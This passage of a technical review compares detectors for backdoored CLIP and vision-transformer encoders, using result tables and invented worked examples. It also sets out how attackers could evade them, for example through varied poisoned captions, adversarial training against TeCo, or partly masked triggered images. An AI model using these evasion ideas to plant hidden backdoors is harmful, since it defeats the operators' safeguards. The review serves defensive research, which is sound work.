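| SCALE-UP | 0.577 | 0.543 | 0.427 |
| STRIP | 0.456 | 0.480 | 0.466 |

SCALE-UP and STRIP alter the image and do not use the wording of the text. The three detectors in the middle use the same evidence as Subspace Detection, but each compares the image with only one kind of rewording. On average, they are not much better than chance. Some work on particular attacks, but a rewording that exposes WaNet may fail on another trigger, and the operator does not know which trigger to expect. Translation is probably also weak because CLIP learned mostly from English captions, so a caption in another language can lose its match with clean images too.

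The average of 0.922 is not directly comparable with BDetCLIP's averages of 0.946 to 0.975 on ImageNet, because the seven attacks used here are probably harder to detect than the four that Niu and colleagues used. SCALE-UP averaged only 0.577 here, compared with 0.715 to 0.743 in Niu and colleagues' tests on the same type of encoder. Plain patches are the only trigger with figures for both Subspace Detection and BDetCLIP. On these, Subspace Detection reached 0.962, and BDetCLIP reached between 0.930 and 0.990 depending on the target class.

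Scores also vary around the average. Subspace Detection reached 0.994 on Carlini and Terzis's attack and 0.931 on WaNet. If the patch figure also comes from ImageNet-1K, the remaining four attacks average about 0.89. SIG is one of the weaker cases.

The detector depends on the encoder's prediction, which is often wrong. If Song and colleagues' encoders were about as accurate as those of Niu and colleagues (54% on clean ImageNet images), the detector compared nearly half of the clean images with rewordings of the wrong caption. An AUROC of 0.922 would then mean that these mistakes do little harm, perhaps because a wrong label usually names something similar, such as another breed of dog. The lower scores on paintings and sketches fit this explanation, since encoders make more mistakes on them and the wrong labels are probably less similar to the right ones. Operators whose images don't look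 like web photographs should expect more false alarms than on ImageNet-1K.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

Changing the direction of the sampling has the largest effect in the ablation, a test in which the researchers change one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Patch | Carlini and Terzis's attack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples beyond the rewordings (full method) | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.931 |
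| Samples in the opposite direction | 0.525 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| One kind of rewording, worst case | 0.749 | – | 0.543 |
| Font changes and paraphrases | 0.953 | – | 0.913 |

With the direction reversed, detection of the patch falls to chance. On WaNet it falls far below chance, with the triggered image closer in about three of four pairs, as in the last row of the invented example. This is good evidence for the shallow-matching account, because the direction would hardly matter if triggered images were simply further from all text.

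For Carlini and Terzis's attack, that simpler explanation may be partly right. The AUROC is still 0.702 with the direction reversed, so triggered images tend to be further away than clean ones even on the far side of the original caption. These images may not be especially close to the exact caption. To change the label, a trigger only needs to make the target class fit better than the other classes, even if the similarity is lower than a real photograph of the target would have.

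Using only one kind of rewording is not enough, even with the subspace and the sampling in place. The worst choice gives 0.749 on the patch and 0.543 on WaNet. Font changes and paraphrases together come within 0.009 of the full method on the patch and 0.018 on WaNet, so an operator with no translation program could leave the translations out. Repeating the Gaussian fit helps little after the second round, and Song and colleagues settled on three rounds.

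### Running it, and getting around it

As with BDetCLIP, an operator with a fixed class list can do all the text computation in advance, because the mixture depends on the predicted caption, not on the image. Each image then requires one pass through the image encoder and $n_s$ distance calculations. Even the distance calculations may be unnecessary, because the average squared distance to the samples depends on the image only through its dot product with the samples' mean. Using one stored vector and one constant per class would probably rank images in nearly the same order.

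In image search, the user's query can replace the predicted caption, so Subspace Detection needs only rewordings of the query and no class list. A language model has to write these rewordings for every new query, which adds delay, although the system can store them for common queries.

An attacker who knows the method could caption the poisoned images with many different paraphrases, translations and styled spellings of the target. Training would then push triggered images towards the target's whole region, and the match would survive rewording. The attacker would need no extra images, since each poisoned image can carry a different caption. Paper Notes lists such adaptive attacks as a limitation of the method.

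Carlini and Terzis's attack is a partial test of this idea because it uses varied web captions. These should make the match deeper and detection harder, yet Subspace Detection did better on this attack than on the patch or WaNet. One possible reason is that the captions are less varied than they look. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) finds poisoned image-text pairs by measuring how close each caption lies to the captions of pairs that are very likely poisoned, which relies on poisoned captions clustering tightly in the embedding space. The paper also cites evidence that CLIP represents the objects in a sentence more reliably than how the sentence combines them. Several hundred English captions about basketball may therefore cover a small area that does not include a translation or a styled spelling. An attack that deliberately included those would be a harder test.

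### Are triggered images insensitive to text, or more sensitive?

Niu and colleagues found that triggered images are insensitive to changes in the text, but Song and colleagues found that they react to such changes more than clean images do. Both groups built working detectors based on their findings.

BDetCLIP's off-topic text keeps the exact words but muddles the meaning, while a paraphrase or translation keeps the meaning but changes the words. BDetCLIP also sums over classes, so an image can be very sensitive to the wording of its target caption and still have a low score. The triggered image in the invented example above loses 0.11 in similarity when the target caption changes, which hardly alters a sum over 1,000 classes.

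Triggered images in these attacks are sensitive to at least some changes in text. If they were insensitive to text in general, rewording the predicted caption would move them away less than it moves clean images, and Subspace Detection would have an AUROC at or below 0.5, but its AUROC is 0.922. Triggered images may still respond weakly to descriptions of the many unrelated classes, because their embeddings contain little information about objects. This is closer to the reason Niu and colleagues give for the effect.

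Suppose instead that a triggered image matches only the exact caption. BDetCLIP's descriptions share only the class name with that caption, so the image should fail to match the target class's descriptions. It should match the off-topic text better, because that text begins with a standard class sentence. For the target class, the difference between the two would then be small or negative, which lowers the BDetCLIP score and helps the detector. This could matter a good deal with three classes, but with 1,000 the target class is one term among many, and shallow matching does not affect the other 999. Shallow matching therefore cannot explain why BDetCLIP works on ImageNet.

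Niu and colleagues replaced the standard sentence with the descriptions and the off-topic texts in their classification test, which allows a rough check. These are the averages over their eight encoders with ant or basketball as the target.

| Text used for every class | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence | 53.9% | 98.7% |
| Descriptions | 47.6% | 86.3% |
| Standard sentence plus off-topic sentence | 29.4% | 65.9% |

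When descriptions replace the standard sentence, clean and triggered images lose about the same proportion of their matches, 12% and 13%. When an off-topic sentence is added, clean images lose 45% and triggered images 33%. The off-topic result supports Niu and colleagues, since triggered images react less when the meaning is muddled. The description result gives little support to the idea that triggered images match only the exact caption, because six in seven were still assigned to the target class after the caption had changed completely. The exception is the label-consistent patch aimed at banana, which almost never worked with the descriptions.

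Labels are a coarse measure, however, because a triggered image can lose much of its similarity to the target and still keep its label if the other classes fit it even worse. These figures are therefore compatible with the growing distances that Song and colleagues measured, but they show that "shallow" is a matter of degree.

Whether a match survives rewording probably also depends on what the attacker trained the model to do. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA. Their detector, Trap on Text, replaces every word of the user's question with a random one. On a clean image, the answer should change and the model should become less certain of it. On a triggered image, the model repeats much the same answer with about the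 same confidence, and the detector flags the image. But the attack trains the model to give one fixed reply to a triggered image whatever the question, so this insensitivity is what the attacker intended and may not carry over to CLIP. An attack on CLIP ties the trigger to particular captions, and the attacker has no reason to make the match independent of the text.

The evidence does not fully establish why either detector works. A direct test would use one backdoored encoder and one set of images to record each image's similarity to the standard sentence, paraphrases, descriptions and off-topic text, separately for the target class and the other classes. If both explanations are right, triggered images will show a large drop in similarity under paraphrase for the target class and unusually small differences elsewhere. The two detection scores would then rest on largely separate evidence,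 and an operator with the text encoder and a class list could compute both from a single image embedding.

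## Altering the image and watching whether the label changes

The oldest test-time detectors were built for ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labelled images and choose among a fixed list of labels. These classifiers have no text encoder, so the detectors alter the image instead of the text. They make several damaged copies of an incoming image, run each copy through the model and check how readily the label changes. They all assume that a trigger sets the label almost by itself, while the label of a clean image depends on the whole picture, so damage should affect the two differently. Niu and colleagues compared three of these detectors with BDetCLIP on backdoored CLIP models and found that the assumption often fails for these models.

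### Blending in other images

In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues draw $N$ random images from a small clean set, blend each with the incoming image and classify the results. In one example, the classifier reads handwritten digits and the trigger is a small square whose target class is 7. A clean 8 gets different labels when blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The same 8 with the square in its corner gets the label 7 in every blend.

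The detection score is the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{c}p_i^{(n)}\log_2 p_i^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{(n)}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log_2 c$ when all $c$ classes are equally likely. STRIP flags images with a low score.

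In this invented example, a three-class system receives a clean photograph of a goldfish and the same photograph with a trigger for the label "banana". The probabilities are listed in the order goldfish, banana, basketball.

| Blended with | Clean image | Entropy | Triggered image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| A fruit bowl | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 |
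| A sports hall | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Average (the score) | | 1.39 | | 0.34 |

The first entropy is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.50. A threshold of 0.8 would flag only the triggered image.

Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean images alone, by fitting a normal distribution to their scores and choosing the value below which 1% should fall. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this gave a threshold of 0.28 for one trigger, and STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. The networks tested were tiny, with fewer than 310,000 parameters. STRIP could not reliably detect a trigger that works only on images of certain classes, because the label then depends on the picture as well as the trigger.

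### Brightening, corrupting and shuffling

In *SCALE-UP* (2023), Guo, Li and colleagues multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cut off anything above the maximum brightness. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},\qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$$

where $C(x)$ is the label of $x$ and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the labels agree. A high score is suspicious. If a clean image keeps its label in two copies and a triggered image in all five, they score 0.4 and 1. At a factor of 11, every pixel above 9% of full brightness becomes white, which destroys most of a photograph. A black-and-white patch does not change at all.

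SCALE-UP averaged an AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks on CIFAR-10, against 0.758 for STRIP. STRIP was no better than chance on warping and sample-specific triggers. Guo and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat their own detector by training the model not to give brightened triggered images the target label. This lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but a little random noise was enough to disable the trigger.

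*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which measures how unevenly an image's label holds up under different corruptions, rather than how stable it is overall. TeCo applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers, and a high score is suspicious. With four corruptions, a clean image with values of 3, 3, 4 and 3 would score 0.43, and a triggered image with values of 6, 1, 6 and 2 would score 2.28. The trigger survives some corruptions completely and breaks under others, whereas ordinary image content degrades at a similar rate under most of them.

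TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 over five datasets, several networks and seven attacks, but how well it works depends on the network. In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He used TeCo's flags to find and remove the neurons responsible for a backdoor. This cut the average attack success rate from 88% to under 2% on one kind of ResNet, but only from 85% to 66% on VGG19, an older convolutional network.

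An attacker can also train against TeCo by penalising the model when triggered and clean images react differently to corruption. Liu and colleagues conclude that this weakens the attack, which holds for their patch trigger but not for a sample-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, which still succeeded on 92% of images, down from 97%, while TeCo's AUROC dropped from 0.868 to 0.591. The same attack left the AUROC above 0.9 on two other datasets, so it does not reliably evade TeCo.

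PatchProcessing cuts the image into tiles, as a vision transformer does. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, repeatedly delete random tiles and, separately, shuffle them, and count how often the label changes. The two counts are

$$F_d(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{C(R_d^{(t)}(x))\neq C(x)\},\qquad F_s(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{C(R_s^{(t)}(x))\neq C(x)\}$$

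where $R_d^{(t)}$ deletes tiles and $R_s^{(t)}$ shuffles them in trial $t$. The detector flags an image if $F_d$ is unusually high or $F_s$ is unusually low. On vision transformers, a patch trigger breaks easily when tiles go missing, so its label changes more often than a clean image's. A trigger spread over the whole picture survives shuffling, so its label changes less often. The direction of the evidence therefore already depended on the type of trigger in ordinary classifiers.

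### What they score on CLIP

Niu and colleagues used the encoders and triggers described earlier for BDetCLIP. They gave STRIP 64 images to blend in. To save time, they limited TeCo to 12 corruptions, with six levels of severity. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the triggers in each test.

| Test images | Encoder | Target class | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
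| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ant | 0.421 | 0.716 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | banana | 0.459 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.946 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | basketball | 0.437 | 0.715 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | ant | 0.295 | 0.761 | 0.845 | 0.942 |
| ImageNet | trained from scratch | banana | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.930 |
| Food-101 | ResNet-50 | baklava | 0.569 | 0.720 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
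| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | dalmatian | 0.770 | 0.609 | 0.775 | 0.983 |

TeCo is the only serious competitor to BDetCLIP. With ResNet-50 and ant as the target, its AUROC was higher than BDetCLIP's on blended triggers (0.974 against 0.943) and lower on patches (0.934 against 0.990). With ViT-B/32, TeCo's AUROC was 0.969 on blended triggers but only 0.714 on patches. On a sample-specific trigger with banana as the target, TeCo scored 0.496, SCALE-UP 0.515 and STRIP 0.351, while BDetCLIP scored 0.927. STRIP and SCALE-UP also performed close to chance in Song and colleagues' tests on ImageNet.

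In Niu and colleagues' results on Caltech-101, TeCo scored only 0.637 on patches and SCALE-UP only 0.632. They describe TeCo as unstable and worse on fine-grained datasets, whose classes look alike, but Food-101 is the more fine-grained of their two small benchmarks, and TeCo scored 0.892 there, about the same as for banana and basketball on ImageNet.

Most Caltech-101 classes are easy to tell apart, so a clean image may keep its label even after heavy brightening, which SCALE-UP treats as a sign of a trigger. This would explain SCALE-UP's result, but each figure comes from one backdoored encoder with one target class, so the result could also be due to that encoder.

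This comparison did not include PatchProcessing. Huang and colleagues call it the encoder version of STRIP and report that it performs poorly on convolutional encoders, which include the ResNet versions of CLIP.

### When the AUROC falls far below 0.5

One of STRIP's worst results was an AUROC of 0.025, on ViT-B/32 with a blended trigger. In 97.5% of random pairs of one triggered and one clean image, the triggered image had the higher entropy and so looked less suspicious. Entropy therefore separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one STRIP assumes.

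STRIP, used as published, would give an operator almost no protection. With an AUROC of 0.025, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches at most about 2.5% of triggered images, because the area under the ROC curve must be at least the true positive rate at that threshold times the remaining 99% of the false positive rate axis.

The obvious fix is to flag high entropy instead, which turns any AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. The table shows how this would change seven of STRIP's results.

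| Encoder and test images | Trigger | Target class | STRIP as published | STRIP reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | blended | ant | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | patch | ant | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | label-consistent patch | ant | 0.606 | 0.394 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | patch | banana | 0.772 | 0.228 |
| Trained from scratch, ImageNet | patch | banana | 0.061 | 0.939 |
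| ResNet-50, Food-101 | blended | baklava | 0.244 | 0.756 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | blended | dalmatian | 0.672 | 0.328 |

On ViT-B/32, reversing the rule makes it useful for detecting the blended trigger, but detection of the patch trigger stays near chance either way. On ResNet-50, reversing it would lose the moderately useful detection of patch triggers. The operator does not know which trigger to expect, so cannot choose which version of the rule to use.

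Knowing the trigger type would not be enough either. Niu and colleagues tested STRIP on patch triggers whose target label was banana. It scored 0.772 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's encoder and 0.061 when they trained an encoder from scratch. The direction also varied in ordinary classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested STRIP against one sample-specific attack on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and got 0.421 with a convolutional network and 0.944 with a transformer.

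Other detectors can also score clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, reports that TeCo's AUROC was 0.048 on one trigger because the corruptions disturbed clean speech more than they disturbed the trigger.

An operator could flag scores at both extremes, much as PatchProcessing combines a high count with a low one. On ViT-B/32 this should catch the blended trigger. It would help with the patch only if triggered images fell at both ends of the clean range, and an AUROC of 0.527 is not enough to tell whether they do. A two-sided rule also flags clean images at both ends, so each end needs a stricter threshold to keep the same FPR.

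### Why the label is a weaker signal in CLIP

An attack on an ordinary classifier trains the model to output one label whenever the trigger is present, usually from many examples. Liu and colleagues, for instance, poisoned 10% of the training set, and Guo and colleagues' theorem for SCALE-UP covers the limit in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones. CLIP's training, by contrast, doesn't use the class list. Its loss pulls triggered images towards certain captions, and the label is whichever class sentence is then closest. Blending or corrupting a triggered image may therefore change the label even if the embedding is still shifted towards the target, because another of the 1,000 class sentences may be closer.

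The poisoning rate probably doesn't fully explain why SCALE-UP did worse in Niu and colleagues' tests. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, counting only the triggered images that the model assigned to the target class. Niu and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of their fine-tuning data, and their triggers nearly always worked, yet SCALE-UP's average AUROC was below 0.78 in all their ImageNet tests.

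Many ImageNet classes resemble each other, so a clean image's label may depend on a small difference in similarity. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.262 with one breed of dog and 0.258 with another, a slight change to the picture can swap the labels while the embedding barely moves. A detector that uses only the label treats this like a complete change of subject. Doan and colleagues' results suggest that the class list can matter a lot. In their tests of a vision transformer with a patch trigger, PatchProcessing wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images with 10 classes, 1.2% with 43 classes of traffic sign and 35% with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

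STRIP can also mistake a clean image for a triggered one, because it measures how uncertain the model is about each blend separately, not whether the label differs between blends. CLIP turns small gaps in similarity into near-certain predictions, so the label can change between blends while entropy stays low. Suppose CLIP labels three blends of a clean image goldfish, banana and basketball, each time giving the chosen label a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The label changes every time, but each blend has an entropy of only 0.16, so the image scores as low as a triggered one.

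The prediction for a triggered image can meanwhile become less certain. If the second picture hides most of a faint blended pattern, the embedding may fall between the target class and the visible content, without clearly matching either. This would produce the reversed scores, though Niu and colleagues did not test the explanation. Faintness alone cannot be the cause, since Gao and colleagues missed only 0.1% of triggered images when they tested an ordinary classifier with a small trigger made 90% transparent.

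### Running time and access

Niu and colleagues timed all the detectors on the same 50,000 ImageNet images.

| Detector | Altered copies per image | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | none | 3 min | 4 ms |
| SCALE-UP | 5 in its standard form | 9 min | 11 ms |
| STRIP | 64 | 253 min | 304 ms |
| TeCo | up to 72 | 637 min | 765 ms |

TeCo takes longer per copy than STRIP because the corruptions take time to compute. Gao and colleagues found ten blends sufficient on traffic signs. Using ten would cut STRIP's time to roughly a sixth but would not correct the direction of its score. Liu and colleagues report that TeCo still works reasonably well with fewer severity levels, so an operator can reduce its computing time too.

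The main reason to consider TeCo or SCALE-UP for CLIP is that both need only the predicted label. They can therefore run on a hosted classifier that returns no embeddings or probabilities, while BDetCLIP and Subspace Detection cannot. TeCo is the better of the two on standard triggers, but on a hosted classifier it needs a separate request for each altered copy, up to 72 per image.

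## Masking the image step by step and watching its embedding

BackdoorIDS, the detector by Huang and colleagues that needs only the image encoder, also damages the incoming image many times, but it tracks the embedding instead of the label. It masks more and more of the image and checks whether the embedding changes steadily or jumps. A jump suggests that something in the image controlled the embedding until the mask covered it.

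### From one image to a cluster count

The detector cuts the image into a grid of 16 by 16 tiles, which makes 256 tiles whatever the image's size. On a 224-by-224 photograph each tile is 14 by 14 pixels. It then blanks out the tiles one at a time in random order, which gives a sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2,\dots$ in which $x_0$ is the original and $x_n$ has $n$ blank tiles. It keeps only the first three quarters of the sequence, about 192 images, because even a clean photograph's embedding changes a lot when almost nothing of the picture is left. The encoder turns these images into embeddings $e_0, e_1, e_2,\dots$

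Next, the detector measures how far apart the first $k$ embeddings are. With the default $k=5$, these belong to the original image and to the copies with one to four blank tiles. Their average cosine distance, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$, gives a radius:

$$r=s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Huang and colleagues set the scaling factor $s$ to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and to 5 for small networks trained from scratch.

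The last step is DBSCAN, a 1996 clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. A point is a core point if a minimum number of points, itself included, lie within the radius $r$ of it. Core points within $r$ of each other belong to the same cluster, and so does any other point within $r$ of a core point. Two groups of embeddings therefore stay separate if no chain of steps of length $r$ or less connects them. BackdoorIDS sets the minimum number to $k$, runs DBSCAN on all the embeddings and flags the image if DBSCAN finds more than one cluster.

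DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every cluster, and common implementations give these points a label of their own. The published rule counts distinct labels, so a single isolated embedding could be enough to flag an image unless the code removes such points first.

In this invented example, a clean image and a triggered image go through a CLIP encoder with $s=50$.

| | Clean image | Triggered image |
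|---|---|---|
| Average distance among the first five embeddings | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| Radius | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Smallest radius that joins the whole sequence into one cluster | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Clusters found | 1 | 2 |

Unlike a clean image's embedding, the triggered image's embedding hardly moves at first, which makes the radius small, and later jumps by far more than that radius.

The example also suggests improving BackdoorIDS by recording the ratio of the third row to the first. This ratio is 12.5 for the clean image and 600 for the triggered one, and BackdoorIDS flags an image when it exceeds $s$. The published detector outputs only the verdict, so it has no AUROC, and an operator who wants a different error rate has to rerun it with another $s$. The ratio would give each image a detection score, and the operator could then choose the threshold from clean images.

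### Why the embedding should jump

Huang and colleagues attribute the jump to what they call attention hijacking and attention restoration. While the trigger is active, it takes nearly all of the encoder's attention, so blanking out ordinary parts of the image barely changes the embedding. Once the blank tiles cover enough of the trigger to disable it, attention returns to what remains of the image, and the embedding moves abruptly to where an ordinary image's would lie. A clean image has no single dominant feature, so each blank tile changes its embedding a little.

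As evidence, they used t-SNE to plot the high-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings of clean images formed a continuous trail, while those of images with patch or blended triggers formed a tight group and a looser one, separated by a gap. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the width of the gap means little, but the detection results show that the embeddings do jump for several attacks.

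Huang and colleagues say the trigger fails when the blank tiles cover almost half of it, but their tests suggest that some triggers fail sooner. The BadCLIP trigger is a 32-pixel square at the centre of a 224-pixel image, and four tiles contain about three quarters of its area. If the detector blanks only half the image, it will blank at most one of those four tiles in about 31% of cases. A trigger that failed only after losing two of them would then escape detection about that often. But the TPR fell only slightly when they halved the masking sequence, so losing one tile is probably enough to disable the trigger in most cases.

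### Which parts of the network carry the trigger

Each layer of a vision transformer has attention heads, which let each tile gather information from the other tiles, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each tile separately. In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the embeddings of triggered images into a sum of contributions from these components to see which ones the backdoor affects.

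One study found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, mostly in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect MLPs in several late layers. Some last-layer heads in a backdoored model kept their original roles, such as responding to colour or location.

This fits the hijacking account for patches, though "nearly all of the attention" looks too strong if some heads are unaffected. It fits less well for blended triggers, because an MLP does not direct attention. Both findings could still be right, because this kind of split attributes to each component what it adds directly to the embedding. A late MLP's share can therefore include trigger information that attention heads collected in an earlier layer.

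*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the BackdoorIDS team, comes closer to He and colleagues' view by dividing hijacking into a complete and a partial form. In the complete form, a visible patch draws nearly all heads to the same spot. In the partial form, a faint pattern over the whole image leads some heads to spread their attention over almost every tile and others to concentrate on a few. This replaces the earlier claim that both kinds of trigger capture attention in the same way.

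BackdoorIDS uses only the embedding, so it does not depend on the answer to this question. It works only if the trigger dominates the output and abruptly loses its effect when covered, whichever components are responsible. Attention maps are therefore weak evidence about whether it will catch a particular trigger.

### Results on five backdoored encoders

Two of the four attacks, BadEncoder and Drupe, target encoders trained on images without captions. In both, the trigger is a white 10-by-10-pixel square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, covering nearly a tenth of it. The test images were house numbers for BadEncoder and traffic signs for Drupe. Drupe also trains the encoder to make the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones as a group.

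The BadCLIP tests used two CLIP encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, that Huang and colleagues had backdoored with data from Conceptual Captions. The target was banana and the test images came from ImageNet. BadVision poisons the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. Its trigger is a faint optimised pattern over the whole image, and the attack succeeds if LLaVA's caption mentions a plane. In every test, 5% of the images carried a trigger.

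The table compares BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing and with DeDe, which trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in percent.

| Attack | Encoder | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8 / 17.4 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 89.0 / 18.5 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8 / 19.2 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 20.9 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1 / 28.4 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 70.2 / 25.3 |
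| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8 / 25.8 | 83.0 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 28.0 |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0 / 23.8 | 41.0 / 27.5 | 7.0 / 29.7 |

BackdoorIDS has the highest TPR in every row and the lowest FPR in all but one. On the two CLIP encoders, it catches 93% to 96% of triggered images but also flags 26% to 28% of clean ones.

The BadVision row is based on only 100 triggered images, of which BackdoorIDS caught 97, so the true rate could easily be a few points lower. The PatchProcessing figure in that row is puzzling, because the method counts label changes and captions have no labels. DetectViT, by the same team, leaves that cell empty and describes label-based detectors as unable to handle captioning.

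### A second test, with more failures

The DetectViT paper also tests BackdoorIDS against more attacks. Several of these target vision transformers trained for ordinary classification, such as the DeiT family in the table.

| Attack | Encoder | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| BadViT (optimised patch) | DeiT-T | 80.8% | 9.7% |
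| Optimised blended trigger | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.0% | 12.8% |
| Label-consistent | ViT-S | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Low-frequency | ViT-S | 0.0% | 26.0% |

The FPR on BadCLIP is 17% here, compared with 26% in the original paper, for the same attack and the same type of encoder. The TPR is also slightly lower. A larger $s$ or $k$ would have this effect, but Huang and colleagues do not mention a change of settings. It is therefore better to treat the 26% as one point on a trade-off between TPR and FPR than as a fixed property of the detector.

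BackdoorIDS's most relevant failure for CLIP is on the optimised blended trigger, where it missed more than half of the triggered images. It caught nearly all of the BadVision images, whose trigger is also an optimised pattern over the whole picture, so a good result on one global trigger does not guarantee a good result on another.

TrojViT plants its backdoor in the classification layer that follows the encoder, so the embedding contains little trace of it. CLIP has no such layer in zero-shot use, but many people add a classifier on top of its embeddings. If that classifier comes from somebody else, BackdoorIDS does not protect against a backdoor inside it.

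The low-frequency trigger is a smooth pattern that changes slowly across the image. BackdoorIDS flagged none of the images carrying it, but flagged about 26% of clean images. Huang and colleagues suggest that the trigger leaves the embedding almost indistinguishable from that of a clean image, but then the detector would have flagged about 26% of the triggered images too. The triggered images do differ from clean ones, in the direction that the detector treats as safe, possibly because the trigger still works with three quarters of the picture blank, so the jump never comes within the part of the sequence that the detector examines. The label-consistent result, also below the FPR, may have a similar cause.

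An attacker might therefore evade the detector by including partly masked triggered images in the poisoned data. The trigger could then keep working until almost nothing is left, or its effect could fade gradually. Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against this attack.

### Choosing the radius, the sample and the grid

Raising the scaling factor $s$ enlarges the radius, so more sequences merge into one cluster and both the TPR and the FPR fall. Huang and colleagues found that the FPR drops sharply at first while the TPR drops only slightly. They recommend a large $s$ when the operator knows nothing about the attack.

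CLIP needs a higher $s$ than small networks because its embeddings change less under masking. The first few blank tiles move a clean image's embedding so little that a radius based on $s=5$ would be tiny, and many clean images would split into several clusters.

Raising $k$ has a similar effect. A larger initial sample ends with more tiles blank, so the average distance and the radius both grow. Huang and colleagues report that the FPR falls quickly and can approach zero, while the TPR stays well above that of the other detectors. However, a larger $k$ also makes it more likely that one of the early blank tiles covers the trigger. The sample then already contains the jump, so the radius becomes large and the detector misses the image.

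A coarser grid gives the clearest published example of the trade-off.

| Grid | BadEncoder TPR | BadEncoder FPR | BadCLIP (ViT-B/32) TPR | BadCLIP (ViT-B/32) FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 91.3% | 12.7% | 86.4% | 6.7% |

On CLIP, the 8-by-8 grid cuts false alarms to about a quarter but misses 14% of triggered images instead of 4%. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra misses to large tiles that cover the trigger too early, and the geometry supports this explanation. With the fine grid, the first four blank tiles hit one of the four main tiles of BadCLIP's central trigger in about 6% of cases. With the coarse grid, the trigger falls on four of only 64 tiles, which raises the chance to 23%. The coarse grid also needs about 48 passes through the encoder instead of 192, so it would be the better default for many operators.

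The length of the sequence matters less. Both rates stay nearly constant when the detector examines between half and nine tenths of the sequence, and the FPR rises sharply only when it continues to a completely blank image. Stopping at half would reduce computation by a third.

The random order in which tiles are masked hardly affects the TPR or FPR. Over ten random seeds on BadCLIP with ViT-B/32, the TPR ranged from 95.0% to 96.5% and the FPR from 25.6% to 25.9%. Only the masking order varied, on one backdoored encoder, so these ranges do not show how much the results would vary between encoders.

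Huang and colleagues call BackdoorIDS zero-shot because it needs no clean images to run. But the right $s$ differs by a factor of ten between the encoders they tried, and an operator with no clean images cannot tell what FPR a given setting produces on their own traffic. With checked images from that traffic, most operators would probably choose a larger $s$ or $k$ than the defaults.

### Noise, compression and running time

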